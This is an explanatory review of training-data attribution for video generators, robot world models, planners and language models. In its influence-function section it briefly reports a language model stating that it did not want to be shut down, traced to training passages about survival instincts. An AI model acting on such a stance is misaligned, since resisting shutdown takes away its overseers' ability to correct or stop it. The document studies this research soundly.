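Wu and colleagues measured how much two of these approximations change the ranking. Scores from gradients compressed to 128 numbers had a rank correlation of 0.469 with scores from full gradients. With 512 numbers the correlation was 0.747, and with 2,048 it was 0.761. Error from random compression should keep shrinking as more numbers are kept, so something else may be limiting the agreement at the larger sizes.

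In a separate test, scores from the single noise level had a rank correlation of 0.66 with scores averaged over ten evenly spaced levels. Motive uses both shortcuts, which probably lowers the agreement further.

Ten levels may also be too few for a reliable comparison. In *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers*, Bettencourt, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied Motive's scoring method to Wan2.1 with up to 768 noise levels per clip. The table shows how well rankings from fewer levels agreed with the ranking from all 768. For the last column, the researchers divided the range of noise levels into equal bands and drew one level from each.

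| Noise levels per clip | Agreement, levels drawn at random | Agreement, one level from each band |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.065 | 0.166 |
| 16 | 0.245 | 0.407 |
| 64 | 0.616 | 0.805 |
| 256 | 0.813 | 0.916 |

Even 16 well-spread levels gave a poor match, so agreement with a ten-level average is weak evidence that a single level is enough. But Bettencourt and colleagues used only 11 clips, and the figures could differ for a pool of thousands. They also didn't check whether the more stable rankings lead to better fine-tuning.

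All these figures compare a fast score with a slower version of the same score. They don't show how well either one predicts the result of retraining, which is what the linear datamodeling score measures.

A newer method, described in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026), avoids some of the shortcuts. It uses an approximate Hessian where Motive uses the identity, and it doesn't need random projections. Liu, Serrà and colleagues also train a second network to reproduce the resulting rankings from the diffusion model's internal activations, without computing gradients for each clip.

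### Ten kinds of motion

Wu and colleagues drew pools of 10,000 clips from two video collections, VIDGEN-1M and 4DNeX-10M. Their queries covered ten kinds of motion: compressing, bouncing, rolling, exploding, floating, free fall, sliding, spinning, stretching and swinging. Natural videos rarely show one of these motions in isolation, so the researchers generated the queries with Google's Veo 3 and kept five physically plausible videos of each kind.

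The researchers fine-tuned each model on the tenth of the pool with the most votes, then generated videos from new prompts, five for each kind of motion. The table shows dynamic degree, a VBench benchmark measure of how often generated videos contain substantial movement. The table also includes a third generator, LTX-2B. The researchers used V-JEPA, a video-recognition model, to select clips with representative motion.

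| Fine-tuning data | Wan2.1 | Wan2.2 | LTX-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6% | 42.0% | 36.5% |
| Whole pool | 42.0% | 45.3% | 38.9% |
| Random tenth | 41.3% | 41.6% | 37.8% |
| Tenth with the most motion | 40.1% | 44.9% | 39.6% |
| Tenth chosen with V-JEPA | 41.6% | 45.6% | 40.2% |
| Tenth chosen by influence, no masks | 43.8% | 43.8% | 41.8% |
| Tenth chosen by Motive | 47.6% | 48.3% | 45.1% |

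Motive did best on all three models. Fine-tuning on the clips it chose raised Wan2.1's score by 8.0 points, compared with 1.7 for a random tenth of the clips, so most of the improvement came from the choice of clips. The masks accounted for 3.8 of the 8.0 points. The results table doesn't show how much these figures vary between fine-tuning runs, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

Motive's scores depend on more than how much motion a clip contains. In the VIDGEN pool, average motion was only 4.3 per cent higher in the tenth of clips it scored highest than in the tenth it scored lowest. Choosing clips by amount of motion worked much less well than using Motive's scores.

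However, more motion doesn't necessarily make a video better. *Proprio* (2026), a paper on physical plausibility in generated video, points out that a realistic video may contain little motion if the scene needs little, and that an unrealistic one may contain too much. VBench also measures how smooth the motion is. Fine-tuning on Motive's clips made almost no difference to smoothness in the Wan models, which stayed at 96.3 per cent on Wan2.1 and went from 97.5 to 97.6 per cent on Wan2.2. On LTX-2B it rose from 94.6 to 95.5 per cent.

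Human judgments are therefore important evidence that the motion improved. Seventeen annotators watched pairs of videos for 50 test cases and chose the video with better motion in each pair.

| Motive compared with | Motive better | Tie | Motive worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74.1% | 12.3% | 13.6% |
| Random tenth | 58.9% | 12.1% | 29.0% |
| Whole pool | 53.1% | 14.8% | 32.1% |
| Influence without masks | 46.9% | 20.0% | 33.1% |

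The annotators preferred Motive in every comparison, but the margin was much narrower against the version without masks. That comparison is the most direct test of the masks, since both versions choose clips by influence.

The scores in both tables come from models fine-tuned on clips chosen by a combined vote across all ten motions. The conference slides *MOTIVE* (Paschalidou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) show examples for clips chosen to improve a single motion, such as a spinning coin and a sliding mug, but no scores, so it is unclear whether clips chosen for rolling improve rolling more than spinning.

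The scores seem to be only partly specific to a motion. On average, about 24 per cent of the top clips for one motion were also top clips for another. For bouncing and floating, the overlap was about 45 per cent. Wu and colleagues take this overlap as a sign that the model learns related motions from similar examples. It could also arise because some clips score well for almost any query.

### Choosing useful clips and explaining a fault

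The comparison with a random tenth is good evidence that Motive's clips, as a group, cause better motion. It doesn't show that a particular bad motion came from a particular clip, or that removing that clip would eliminate the motion.

Scores can be accurate enough to help choose training data but too inaccurate to show that a single clip is to blame. Suppose the scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the clips' true benefit, and both follow a bell curve. The top-scoring tenth of clips would then be, on average, about half a standard deviation more beneficial than the average clip, which could make a noticeable difference in training. But roughly three in ten of those chosen clips would be worse than average.

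The queries were also unsuitable for finding the cause of a fault, because they all showed good motion from a different generator. The scores estimate which clips would help Wan reproduce that motion. To investigate a fault, researchers would use one of Wan's own bad videos as the query, such as one in which a wheel slides without turning. Wu and colleagues list this as future work.

Motive is meant to choose clips before fine-tuning, so it scores them with a model that hasn't yet been fine-tuned on them. Even a high-scoring clip can't have caused that model's existing errors unless it was also in the pretraining data.

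The published examples of clips with negative scores are mostly static footage, cartoons and shots in which only the camera moves. Wu and colleagues don't compare models fine-tuned with and without such clips, so their experiments don't show that these clips do any harm. They suggest filtering them out as another direction for future work.

Some of the method's other limits matter more for diagnosis than for choosing data. Motive gives each clip a single score, so it may miss a harmful second in a long, otherwise harmless clip. It also doesn't account for guidance, a common setting that makes a generator follow its prompt more closely and can change the motion in the video.

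A removal test would be practical because fine-tuning on 10,000 clips takes far less computation than pretraining. Researchers would need a fault that appears only after fine-tuning. They could use the faulty videos as queries, remove the 100 highest-scoring clips, and fine-tune again from the same pretrained weights with the same random choices. If the fault became much rarer than after removing 100 random clips, the high-scoring clips would be a cause. Also testing the removal of 100 clips that merely look similar to the faulty videos would show whether the masks help find the clips responsible. Kang and colleagues' reversing balls would be a good first test, since the mirrored clips are already known to cause the reversals.

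*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) includes removal tests of this kind for still images. The researchers removed training images with high influence scores, retrained the model with the same random seed and generated the target image again. In one example, where the target was a car, the retrained model still produced a car after they removed random images or images that looked similar. After they removed the images with high influence scores, it produced something between a car and a horse.

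### Why pretraining data stay out of reach

Wan had learned to generate motion before Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it, so many of its faults probably come from pretraining. Outside researchers can't score pretraining clips they don't have, which Wu and colleagues give as one reason to focus on fine-tuning.

Even with access, scoring the clips would take a lot of computation. At 54 seconds per clip, 100 million clips would take 1.5 million processor-hours, or about two months on 1,000 processors. A large company could do that, but the scores might not be reliable, because they would use gradients from the finished model, and the model's weights were very different when it trained on the early clips. In Deng and colleagues' tests on other kinds of model, influence estimates became less accurate as the number of later training steps grew.

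Scoring only the fine-tuning clips can be misleading if the fault comes from pretraining, because the method ranks the clips even if none of them caused the fault. Developers can check for this by giving the same prompts to the pretrained model. If it makes the same mistake just as often, the fine-tuning clips probably didn't cause it, although better clips might have corrected it.

### Models that respond to actions

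Wu and colleagues propose extending Motive to world models. The method needs only a gradient for each clip, so it should also work on a video model that takes actions as input. But a motion mask doesn't distinguish the effects of an action from other movement. If a robot pushes a cup while a fan turns behind it, the mask highlights both the cup and the fan.

*CAER* finds the parts of a video that an action affects by comparing the model's predictions with and without the action. It gives more weight to the places where the two predictions differ. The paper uses these weights to improve training, but they could also replace Motive's masks when scoring clips. This wouldn't work for a model that ignores actions, because its two predictions would be the same.

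Other researchers have improved action-conditioned video models without tracing errors to individual clips. *PROWL* (2026) describes a program that searches a Minecraft environment for action sequences that the model predicts badly, then fine-tunes the model on them. This method, like Bateman and colleagues' targeted episodes, suits errors caused by missing data. If the errors come from faulty recordings, such as robot clips labelled with the wrong actions, new data may only dilute those recordings, and developers who want to remove them still have to find them.

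## Robots and planning agents: separating the model's faults from the planner's

When a robot fails because its planner uses accurate predictions poorly, searching the world model's training data won't find the cause. Developers therefore need to know how much of a failure came from the model before they look for the training data responsible.

One way to tell whether the model or the planner is at fault is to compare the planner's choice with a solution known to work. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for two simulated tasks. The planner proposes many possible plans, and the world model gives each one a score, which is lower for plans it predicts will go well. In PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, the known solution scored 0.091, while the best of the planner's 900 recorded candidates scored 0.33. The model ranked the known solution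 best, but the planner never proposed it. When the researchers added actions from recorded demonstrations to the candidates, the lowest-scoring plan worked. In a door-opening task, the model was at fault because it gave the planner's plan a lower score than the known solution and predicted that the door would open, but the door stayed half open.

Some failures depend on both the model and the planner. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) describes a block-pushing scene in which the researchers kept the model the same and changed the planner's effort at a single point. The robot succeeded with four rounds of refinement but failed with twelve, even though the twelve-round plan had a better predicted score. The extra search probably led to a plan that the model overrated, so either a better model or less searching could have prevented the failure.

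### Why a record of failures can't divide the blame

Without a known solution, the division is harder. *Dual-Frontier* defines it by asking what the same planner would have achieved with a perfect world model. The return is the total reward from a run:

planner's share = best possible return − return with a perfect model

model's share = return with a perfect model − actual return

The two shares add up to the whole loss. The paper uses a two-step example to prove that runs of the robot may give no information about how to split that loss.

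Suppose a robot goes through one of three doors and earns 10 points if it reaches a storeroom and picks up a parcel there. Door A always leads to an empty room, door B sometimes leads to the storeroom, and door C always does. The world model wrongly predicts that all three doors lead to an empty room. The planner is also faulty, because it compares only doors A and B and chooses A if they tie. The robot therefore goes through door A every time and never earns the 10 points.

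| How often door B leads to the storeroom | Average return with a perfect model | Model's share of the loss | Planner's share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 30% of the time | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In all three worlds, the robot goes through door A, finds an empty room and scores 0. More runs would look the same. Reading the planner's code and the model's predictions doesn't help either, because both are the same in every row. No method that relies on this information can guarantee an error of less than half the loss, or 5 points here, and the safest guess is an even split.

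The robot's runs test only the model's prediction about door A, which is correct. A model can therefore have no error on the robot's own runs and still cause the whole loss.

Engineers could settle this by sending the robot through door B many times. One successful trip would show that the robot can get through, but not whether it succeeds 30 per cent of the time or always. If 30 of 100 trips succeeded, they could estimate the true rate at roughly 21 to 39 per cent and the model's share at about 2 to 4 points. They would also need to know that door C works, since the best possible return depends on it. Alternatively, they could replace the learned model with an accurate simulator, carry out the planner's new plan several times and compare the average returns. This measures the model's share directly, but few real robots have a simulator that accurate.

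*Dual-Frontier* also reports a test on 400 pairs of small simulated worlds. The two worlds in each pair had the same learned model and the same record, and differed only in the result of one untried action. From the record alone, the program attributed the loss correctly 50.25 per cent of the time, which is about chance. After enough trials of the untried actions, it was right every time.

The size of a prediction error is also a poor guide to its share of the loss. If a tiny error makes a planner switch to a much worse action, that error accounts for the whole difference. The model's share can even be negative, when a wrong prediction leads a limited planner to a better action.

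Classifying a robot's failures by watching it doesn't establish their internal cause. For example, the labels in *WorldFailBench* (2026) separate planning failures, such as closing a cabinet before putting the object inside, from failures to carry out a movement, but they describe only visible behaviour.

### Finding the steps that matter

A long run may contain thousands of wrong predictions, most of them harmless. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, look for the few that matter. They start with a policy (a program that chooses actions directly from what the agent observes) that has done well inside a world model but badly in reality. At each step of the real run, their method can either keep what happened or substitute the world model's prediction. It replays the run with different combinations of substitutions and measures how much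 of the lost return each combination recovers.

The blame for a step is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. It is the average amount that substituting the step adds, over every possible order of substitutions. If substituting either of two steps alone recovers 2 points but substituting both recovers 6, each step adds 2 points when it comes first and 4 when it comes second, so each step's blame is 3. Testing the steps one at a time would account for only 4 of the 6 points.

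A run of T steps has 2ᵀ combinations, far too many to try, so the program splits the run into two blocks and substitutes whole blocks at a time. It discards any block with almost no effect, splits the others in half and repeats. For a run of about 1,750 steps, this takes 11 rounds. The shortcut assumes few steps matter and that their effects are all in the same direction. If a harmful error and a helpful one fall in the same block, their effects can cancel and the program may discard both.

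In one experiment, the ordinary Atari game Pong stood in for the world model, and a version in which the screen sometimes went black stood in for reality. The policy scored 21 in the ordinary game and 15 in the altered one. Only two of the blackouts, at steps 536 and 1311, caused the drop. The first didn't affect the score until about step 600, so a developer who examined only the moment when the point was lost would have missed the blackout that caused it.

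The method needed 156 replays for recordings of 3,000 steps. Without the repeated halving, it needed an average of 4,200 replays for recordings of only 300 steps, and it failed on the longest recordings even with 5,000 replays.

These tests are easier than the real problem, because Li and colleagues altered existing games instead of training a world model. A learned model is slightly wrong at almost every step, so a failure may have more causes than in these tests. The program also has to return the environment to an earlier state and continue from there, which is simple in a game but rarely possible with a physical robot.

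If the method works on learned models, it could narrow the search before anyone examines the training data. Developers could calculate influence scores for the model's error at two steps instead of its average error over 1,750 steps. The average would consist mostly of harmless errors, much as the background dominated the loss in Wu and colleagues' video clips. Li and colleagues also suggest collecting new data at the steps with the most blame, which would suit errors caused by missing records.

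### Convincing videos and bad decisions

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) shows why developers can't reliably spot a bad model by looking at its videos. The paper's world models generate a video for each action the planner is considering, and the planner favours the actions with the best predicted results. The researchers measured the planner's regret, which is how far its choice falls short of the best available action, scaled so that the best action scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average.

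They also controlled the training data by varying the share of clips that showed anything other than the robot's default action. Most clips showed the default action. The table gives average regret over four tasks, including kicking a ball in simulated wind and pushing blocks on a table.

| Remedy | 0.5% other actions | 5% other actions | 25% other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
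| More weight on rare clips | 0.626 | 0.253 | 0.173 |
| More simulated rollouts per action | 0.646 | 0.240 | 0.115 |
| 300 new clips | 0.436 | – | – |
| Remedies chosen case by case | 0.385 | 0.178 | 0.107 |

The top row is good evidence that missing data cause bad decisions, because the model's design and the planner stayed the same. The remedies fit this explanation, since only new clips made a large difference when other actions were very rare.

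To choose a remedy, Kim and colleagues calculate what they call a certificate. For each alternative action b, it is

certificate = predicted advantage over b − ε × ‖α_b − α_planner‖

Here ε is the model's estimated error in scoring actions. The α terms compare how often a strategy takes each action with how often that action appears in the training data. If a planner always picks an action found in 2 per cent of the clips, α is 50 for that action. A decision passes if no alternative has a certificate below a small tolerance. A decision can therefore fail because the model is inaccurate, because the chosen action is rare in the data, or because the predicted advantage is too small.

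In the simulated block-pushing task, the 22 per cent of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. The 22 per cent with the most accurate images had a regret of 0.49, worse than the 0.26 for the remainder. The ordinary model made more realistic videos than the model chosen with the certificate (it scored 22 against 80, where lower is better), but its regret was 3.1 times as high.

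*ATM* (2026) found a similar mismatch in models that predict internal states instead of video. In three tasks, prediction loss was a poor guide to planning performance. A better guide was how easily the action could be worked out from the states before and after it.

Kim and colleagues' results also suggest a practical way to separate the planner's faults from the model's, which is to have the planner consider more actions and see whether regret falls. When other actions made up 5 per cent of the block-pushing data, considering 128 actions instead of 16 cut the regret of one version of the model from 0.39 to 0.18, so too little searching had caused part of the loss. When they made up 0.5 per cent, the same change left the ordinary model's regret at about 0.75, because more searching can't help much when the model hasn't learned what the actions do.

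In the same task, adding clips reduced regret more than choosing them carefully did. Adding 300 clips from the original source lowered regret from 0.73 to 0.38. Spreading the new clips evenly over all actions lowered it to 0.31, and collecting them where the certificate showed gaps lowered it to about 0.30. Targeting had a clearer advantage when the researchers had to divide the clips between well-covered and poorly covered situations. In that case, targeting reached a regret of 0.13 with 600 clips, while an even division needed 900.

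### Scoring demonstrations by a robot's success

The certificate shows which actions lack data, but it doesn't score individual recordings. Two methods, CUPID and TUCO, do score recordings, though for policies rather than world models. These policies learn by imitation. People or programs record successful demonstrations, and training makes the policy more likely to choose the same actions in the same situations.

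Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate how each demonstration affects the robot's expected return, J. A successful run counts as 1 and a failed run as −1. Using J as the output in the influence function gives

influence of demonstration d on J = −∇J · H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

The difficulty is ∇J, because success depends on how the world responds to the robot, and nobody has a formula for that. Agia and colleagues use a standard result from reinforcement learning:

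∇J = average over runs of (R × ∇ log p(run))

where R is the return of a run and p its probability. That probability is a product of two kinds of factor, the policy's chance of choosing each action and the world's chance of responding as it did. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The policy's weights don't affect how the world responds, so those terms have a gradient of zero and drop out. This leaves

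∇ log p(run) = sum over steps of ∇ log π(action | state)

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the action. Putting this back into the influence function gives, apart from a constant for the length of the run,

influence of d on J = average over runs of (R × sum over steps of the influence of d on log π(action | state))

The researchers run the robot 25 to 100 times and use TRAK to estimate whether each demonstration made the actions in those runs more or less likely. A demonstration's score rises for encouraging the actions in successful runs and falls for encouraging the actions in failed ones. They then remove the lowest-scoring demonstrations, or add the highest-scoring ones from a new batch, and retrain.

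The most informative test involved a robot arm tucking a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and the rest picked it up. For the test, the researchers changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. After retraining on data chosen with CUPID, the policy picked the bin up more often and succeeded 84 to 88 per cent of the time. Every sliding demonstration had succeeded, so a search for bad recordings would not have flagged them. A method that favours consistent demonstrations failed here because it treated the more varied pick-up demonstrations as low quality.

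In another test, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf sideways, or upwards if another book lay on top. In the training data, sideways pulls appeared more often in front of a white background, and the policy learned to rely on the colour. With a white background, it succeeded in 11 of 25 trials and often failed by pulling sideways, which made the top book fall. After CUPID filtered the data, it succeeded in 21. A rival method, which compares the scenes in successful and failed runs, appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book instead of the background.

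CUPID also improved the success rate by 38 per cent in a task where the robot ties a figure-of-eight knot. The gains depend on the data, though. In one simulated task, 15 per cent of the demonstrations were enough for the best result, while in another, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. A low score is therefore a reason to test whether a demonstration does harm.

### Choosing simulated data for a real robot

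Simulated demonstrations need much less human effort than real ones, so developers often mix a few real recordings with many simulated ones. In *TUCO*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied which simulated demonstrations to include. For each of three tasks, they had ten recordings of a real robot succeeding and a pool of 1,200 simulated demonstrations, from which each selection method chose 600. They used the ten real recordings both as training data and as the standard for scoring the simulated demonstrations.

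TUCO gives every simulated demonstration ten influence scores, one for each real run. Their sum measures how useful the demonstration is overall, as in CUPID, and their pattern shows which runs it supports. Suppose there were only two real runs, and three demonstrations had scores of (4, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). All three have the same sum, but a selection of two supports both runs only if it includes the third demonstration. TUCO selects demonstrations one at a time, favouring those with a high sum and a pattern unlike those of the demonstrations already chosen.

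The researchers trained a new policy on each selection and ran it for 40 trials per task. Peg is a peg-insertion task, and StackCube and CupCake are other manipulation tasks.

| Training data | Peg | StackCube | CupCake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 real demonstrations | 15.0% | 35.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| 10 real + all 1,200 simulated | 17.5% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 25.8% |
| 10 real + random 600 | 7.5% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% |
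| 10 real + 600 chosen by CUPID | 75.0% | 65.0% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| 10 real + 600 chosen by TUCO | 82.5% | 75.0% | 100.0% | 85.8% |

The comparison with random selection shows that the gain didn't come from using fewer simulated demonstrations. TUCO's advantage over random selection was statistically significant for Peg and CupCake but not for StackCube. Most of the improvement came from the influence scores, since CUPID already reached 73.3 per cent. On Peg, TUCO succeeded 33 times and CUPID 30. When Zhu and colleagues transferred demonstrations between two simulators, adding the pattern of scores improved success by only 2.1 points on average.

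In group attribution, a source can seem unimportant because its helpful and harmful parts offset each other. The second row of the table shows that removing the simulator as a single source would have lowered average success by only 9 points. Developers might have concluded that its data hardly mattered, even though half of that data could raise success to 85.8 per cent.

TUCO is less suited to explaining failures. All ten real runs were successes, so its scores estimate which demonstrations support success. A demonstration with a low score may be irrelevant rather than harmful. CUPID can use failed runs, and in the recycling-bin test it had only failed runs to use.

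### What carries over to models that predict outcomes

Both studies judged data by the robot's success at the task instead of by average loss. Kim and colleagues' results support doing the same for world models, since accurate video didn't lead to good decisions. The warning about sources also applies to them, because it doesn't depend on whether the network chooses actions or predicts their results.

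The advice about which recordings to delete doesn't apply to world models. Removing demonstrations of a bad strategy helps an imitation policy because the policy copies its data, but a world model has to predict what the bad strategy leads to. Without the sliding demonstrations, it would learn less about sliding. Adding recordings in which the unevenly weighted bin gets stuck would be a better repair. Yin and colleagues' robot experiments are consistent with this, since models trained on human demonstrations too often predicted success for attempts that failed.

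CUPID's derivation needs changing too. It works because the policy's weights directly set the probability of each action. A world model's weights affect the robot only through the planner, and if the planner always takes the top-ranked action, a small change in the weights usually changes nothing and occasionally changes the whole plan. The gradient is then either zero or undefined. Kim and colleagues' planner avoids this problem by choosing actions with probabilities that vary smoothly with their predicted value:

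probability of action a ∝ (how often a occurs in the data) × exp(predicted value of a / β)

A small β makes the planner favour the top-ranked action more strongly. With this kind of planner, developers could use CUPID's formula to estimate how a training clip affects the robot's success through its effect on the world model. None of these studies has tested this, and the estimates would apply only to that combination of model and planner.

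Attribution is also harder when the robot's own runs become training data, as the agent's did in the FrozenLake experiment. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that influence functions and TracIn assume a fixed dataset. They therefore miss a clip's effect on what the robot records next.

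## Language models: answers assembled from many documents

CUPID and TUCO score one demonstration at a time. These scores are harder to interpret when a model combines many records into knowledge that no single record contains, as the taxi models did when they learned a street map from routes. Researchers have studied this most closely in language models, because anyone can read a training document and check whether the answer is in it.

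### A city that no document names

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on questions about five places with invented names such as "City 50337". Each example gave the distance or compass direction between one of these places and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. The places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, but no example gave their real names. The researchers added noise to the distances so the model couldn't match them with figures it had memorised.

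The model was fine-tuned once on each of 25,225 examples, 5,045 for each place. Averaged over ten training runs, it named the right city 56 per cent of the time. It also gave a 57 per cent probability to the right local food when the other choices came from neighbouring countries. When the researchers instead put up to 200 examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, the model essentially failed. This suggests that the fine-tuned model worked out the locations during fine-tuning and didn't simply recall stored examples when asked.

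The model's distances were off by an average of 283 kilometres for faraway cities, and by more for cities within 2,000 kilometres. Treutlein and colleagues think the model had trouble producing distances shorter than those in its training data. If so, it could correctly identify a place as Paris and still get the distance to a nearby city wrong, because it hadn't been trained on examples of such short distances.

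### What one distance contributes

A single distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle around a known one. A second circle crosses the first at two points, and a third usually shows which point is right. With thousands of noisy distances, a surveyor would choose the location that makes the total squared error as small as possible. If the known cities lie evenly in all directions, an error of e kilometres in one of n distances moves that location by about

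shift = 2e/n

The 2 appears because each distance constrains the location in only one of the map's two dimensions.

Suppose that all 5,045 examples for Paris gave distances and that one distance was 5,000 kilometres too long. The error would move the estimate by about 2 kilometres, leaving it still in Paris. Deleting an ordinary example with 100 kilometres of noise would move the estimate by only 40 metres. Moving it halfway to Brussels would take about 70 errors of 5,000 kilometres, all in the same direction. But if all 5,045 examples were deleted, the model could only guess, so the examples cause the answer as a group even though hardly any of them matters alone.

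A neural network doesn't solve the surveyor's equation, so a false distance could have a larger effect than this, especially late in training. An experimenter could measure the effect by corrupting one example and retraining several times.

In another of Treutlein and colleagues' tasks, some accurate records are evidence against the right conclusion. The model trains on single flips of a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time, and has to distinguish it from one that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80 per cent coin by 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, and each tail by 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. About a fifth of the flips land tails, and each of these is evidence for the wrong answer. A perfectly accurate influence score would mark them as harmful, but deleting them would teach the model that the coin always lands heads.

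The researchers calculated that telling these coins apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' answers were often wrong, but the probabilities they gave indicated the correct coin in 22 of 24 fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight of GPT-4.

Results were less reliable for more complex patterns, and the researchers built narrow datasets for each task, which makes the inference easier than it would be in ordinary text. They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which doesn't give outsiders the weights needed to calculate influence scores. No published study appears to have calculated these scores for the city task on an open model. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found that adding a single learned vector to a model's activations can reproduce this kind of inference, including in the city task. The thousands of distances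 in the training data may therefore all shift the model's activations in much the same direction.

### Grammar learned from indirect evidence

The closest later test of attribution concerns grammar. A language model should prefer "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" to the same sentence ending in "herself", and it can learn such preferences from sentences that don't contain the construction. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used influence functions to find those sentences for 15 grammatical phenomena.

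For each one, they ranked the sentences in a Wikipedia corpus by their influence on the model's preference and filtered out those that contained the construction. They then removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus, and trained small models from scratch without them. In every case, accuracy fell further than it did after removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences chosen for a different phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of 0.3 points, so the effect was mostly specific to the phenomenon the sentences were chosen for.

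This is strong evidence that the sentences matter as a group, but 12 points divided among 60,000 sentences is only 0.0002 points each. The evidence may also be more direct than it looks, because some of the filters remove a construction only when it contains the test's own words. The largest drops were generally on phenomena that the models hadn't learned well in the first place.

### How widely influence spreads

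Until 2023, researchers had calculated influence functions only for models with at most hundreds of millions of weights. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to calculate them for models with up to 52 billion weights. According to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a small fraction of the data usually accounted for most of the influence on an answer. But the influence of any single passage was much smaller than the information in a typical sentence, so the models didn't appear to be reciting individual passages.

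The scores typically followed a power law, in which influence falls steadily with rank. Suppose, for example, that the second document has half the influence of the first, the third has a third, and so on through 5 million documents. The top 1 per cent would then supply 71 per cent of the influence, but the top document only 6 per cent.

In larger models, influence depended on more abstract similarities. When a model wrote that it did not want to be shut down, the most influential passages for the 810-million-weight model shared phrases such as "continue existing" but were otherwise irrelevant. For the 52-billion-weight model, they involved survival instincts and AIs with humanlike emotions. But influence fell almost to zero when key phrases appeared in reverse order. A document that mentions Paris and then France might therefore have little influence when the prompt mentions France and the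 model has to supply Paris as its capital.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones. Two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, each answered 40 questions of each type. The researchers scored the influence of 5 million documents sampled from the pretraining data, and for each question they checked whether the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents.

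| Measure | Factual questions | Mathematical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the top 500, 7-billion model | 55% | 7.4% |
| Answer in the top 500, 35-billion model | 30% | 0% |
| Influence per document, relative to the information in the answer | Usually higher | Usually lower |
| Same documents influential for similar questions | Rarely | Often |

For mathematics, the influential documents often showed a method. For all 20 questions about the slope of a line through two points, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or equations for calculating slopes. Other documents in the sample contained answers to some of the arithmetic steps but ranked lower. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a procedure from many examples and weren't looking up answers.

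In the 35-billion-parameter model, the top documents held a slightly larger share of the total influence for mathematical answers than for factual ones, although the total was smaller. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence on factual answers over more documents. They also warn that the difference could be noise, since the top document for the most concentrated question had nothing to do with the question.

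The sample was a small part of the pretraining data, so it may have missed rare documents with a large influence. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the mathematical results, because the documents they found were relevant and had similar effects on similar questions. They also left out the fine-tuning data and didn't retrain the models without the pretraining documents they identified.

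### Stating a fact and changing the answer

People who ask where a model learned a fact often want a document that states it. Influence methods search for documents that change the model's answer, and these may not be the ones that state the fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of document using an 8-billion-parameter model and 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia.

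For each fact, they chose ten sentences with TrackStar, the influence method in the GPT-2 comparison, and another ten with BM25, a standard search method that looks for shared words. They also used sentences already labelled as stating the fact. They measured each sentence's effect with a tail-patch score, which here is the change in the probability of the correct answer after one more training step on that sentence.

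| How the sentences were chosen | Facts stated in the top ten | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77% | +0.41% |
| TrackStar | 50% | +0.90% |
| Labelled as stating the fact | All | +0.52% |

Word search was better at finding sentences that stated the fact, but the sentences TrackStar found had more than twice the effect on the answer. Part of word search's advantage may come from the test. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, points out that earlier tests of fact tracing favour documents that share words with the question.

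A sentence that states a fact can have little effect because the model has already learned the fact. Its gradient is then small, like that of a cart reading the model predicts perfectly. Text that doesn't state the fact can still have a large effect, for example by making a common answer more likely. Chang and colleagues' model wrongly answered that the word "Présent" was English. One of the most influential passages was a true but unrelated website notice that repeated "only available in English" many times.

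The researchers also examined 1,592 wrong answers. For 28.5 per cent, at least one influential passage supported the answer, and many of these answers turned out to be acceptable alternatives. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the expected answer was Australia, but both countries have a park by that name. A much larger share of the influential passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was often guessing from loose associations. Errors of this kind don't come from a false statement that could be deleted from the training data.

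Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the same distinction by retraining. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Each fact linked two names that appeared together at least ten times in the training text. The model got about 660 of the facts right (20.5 per cent). For each of these, the researchers removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names, as well as sentences that mentioned only one if that name was fairly rare. They then trained a second model on the remaining text.

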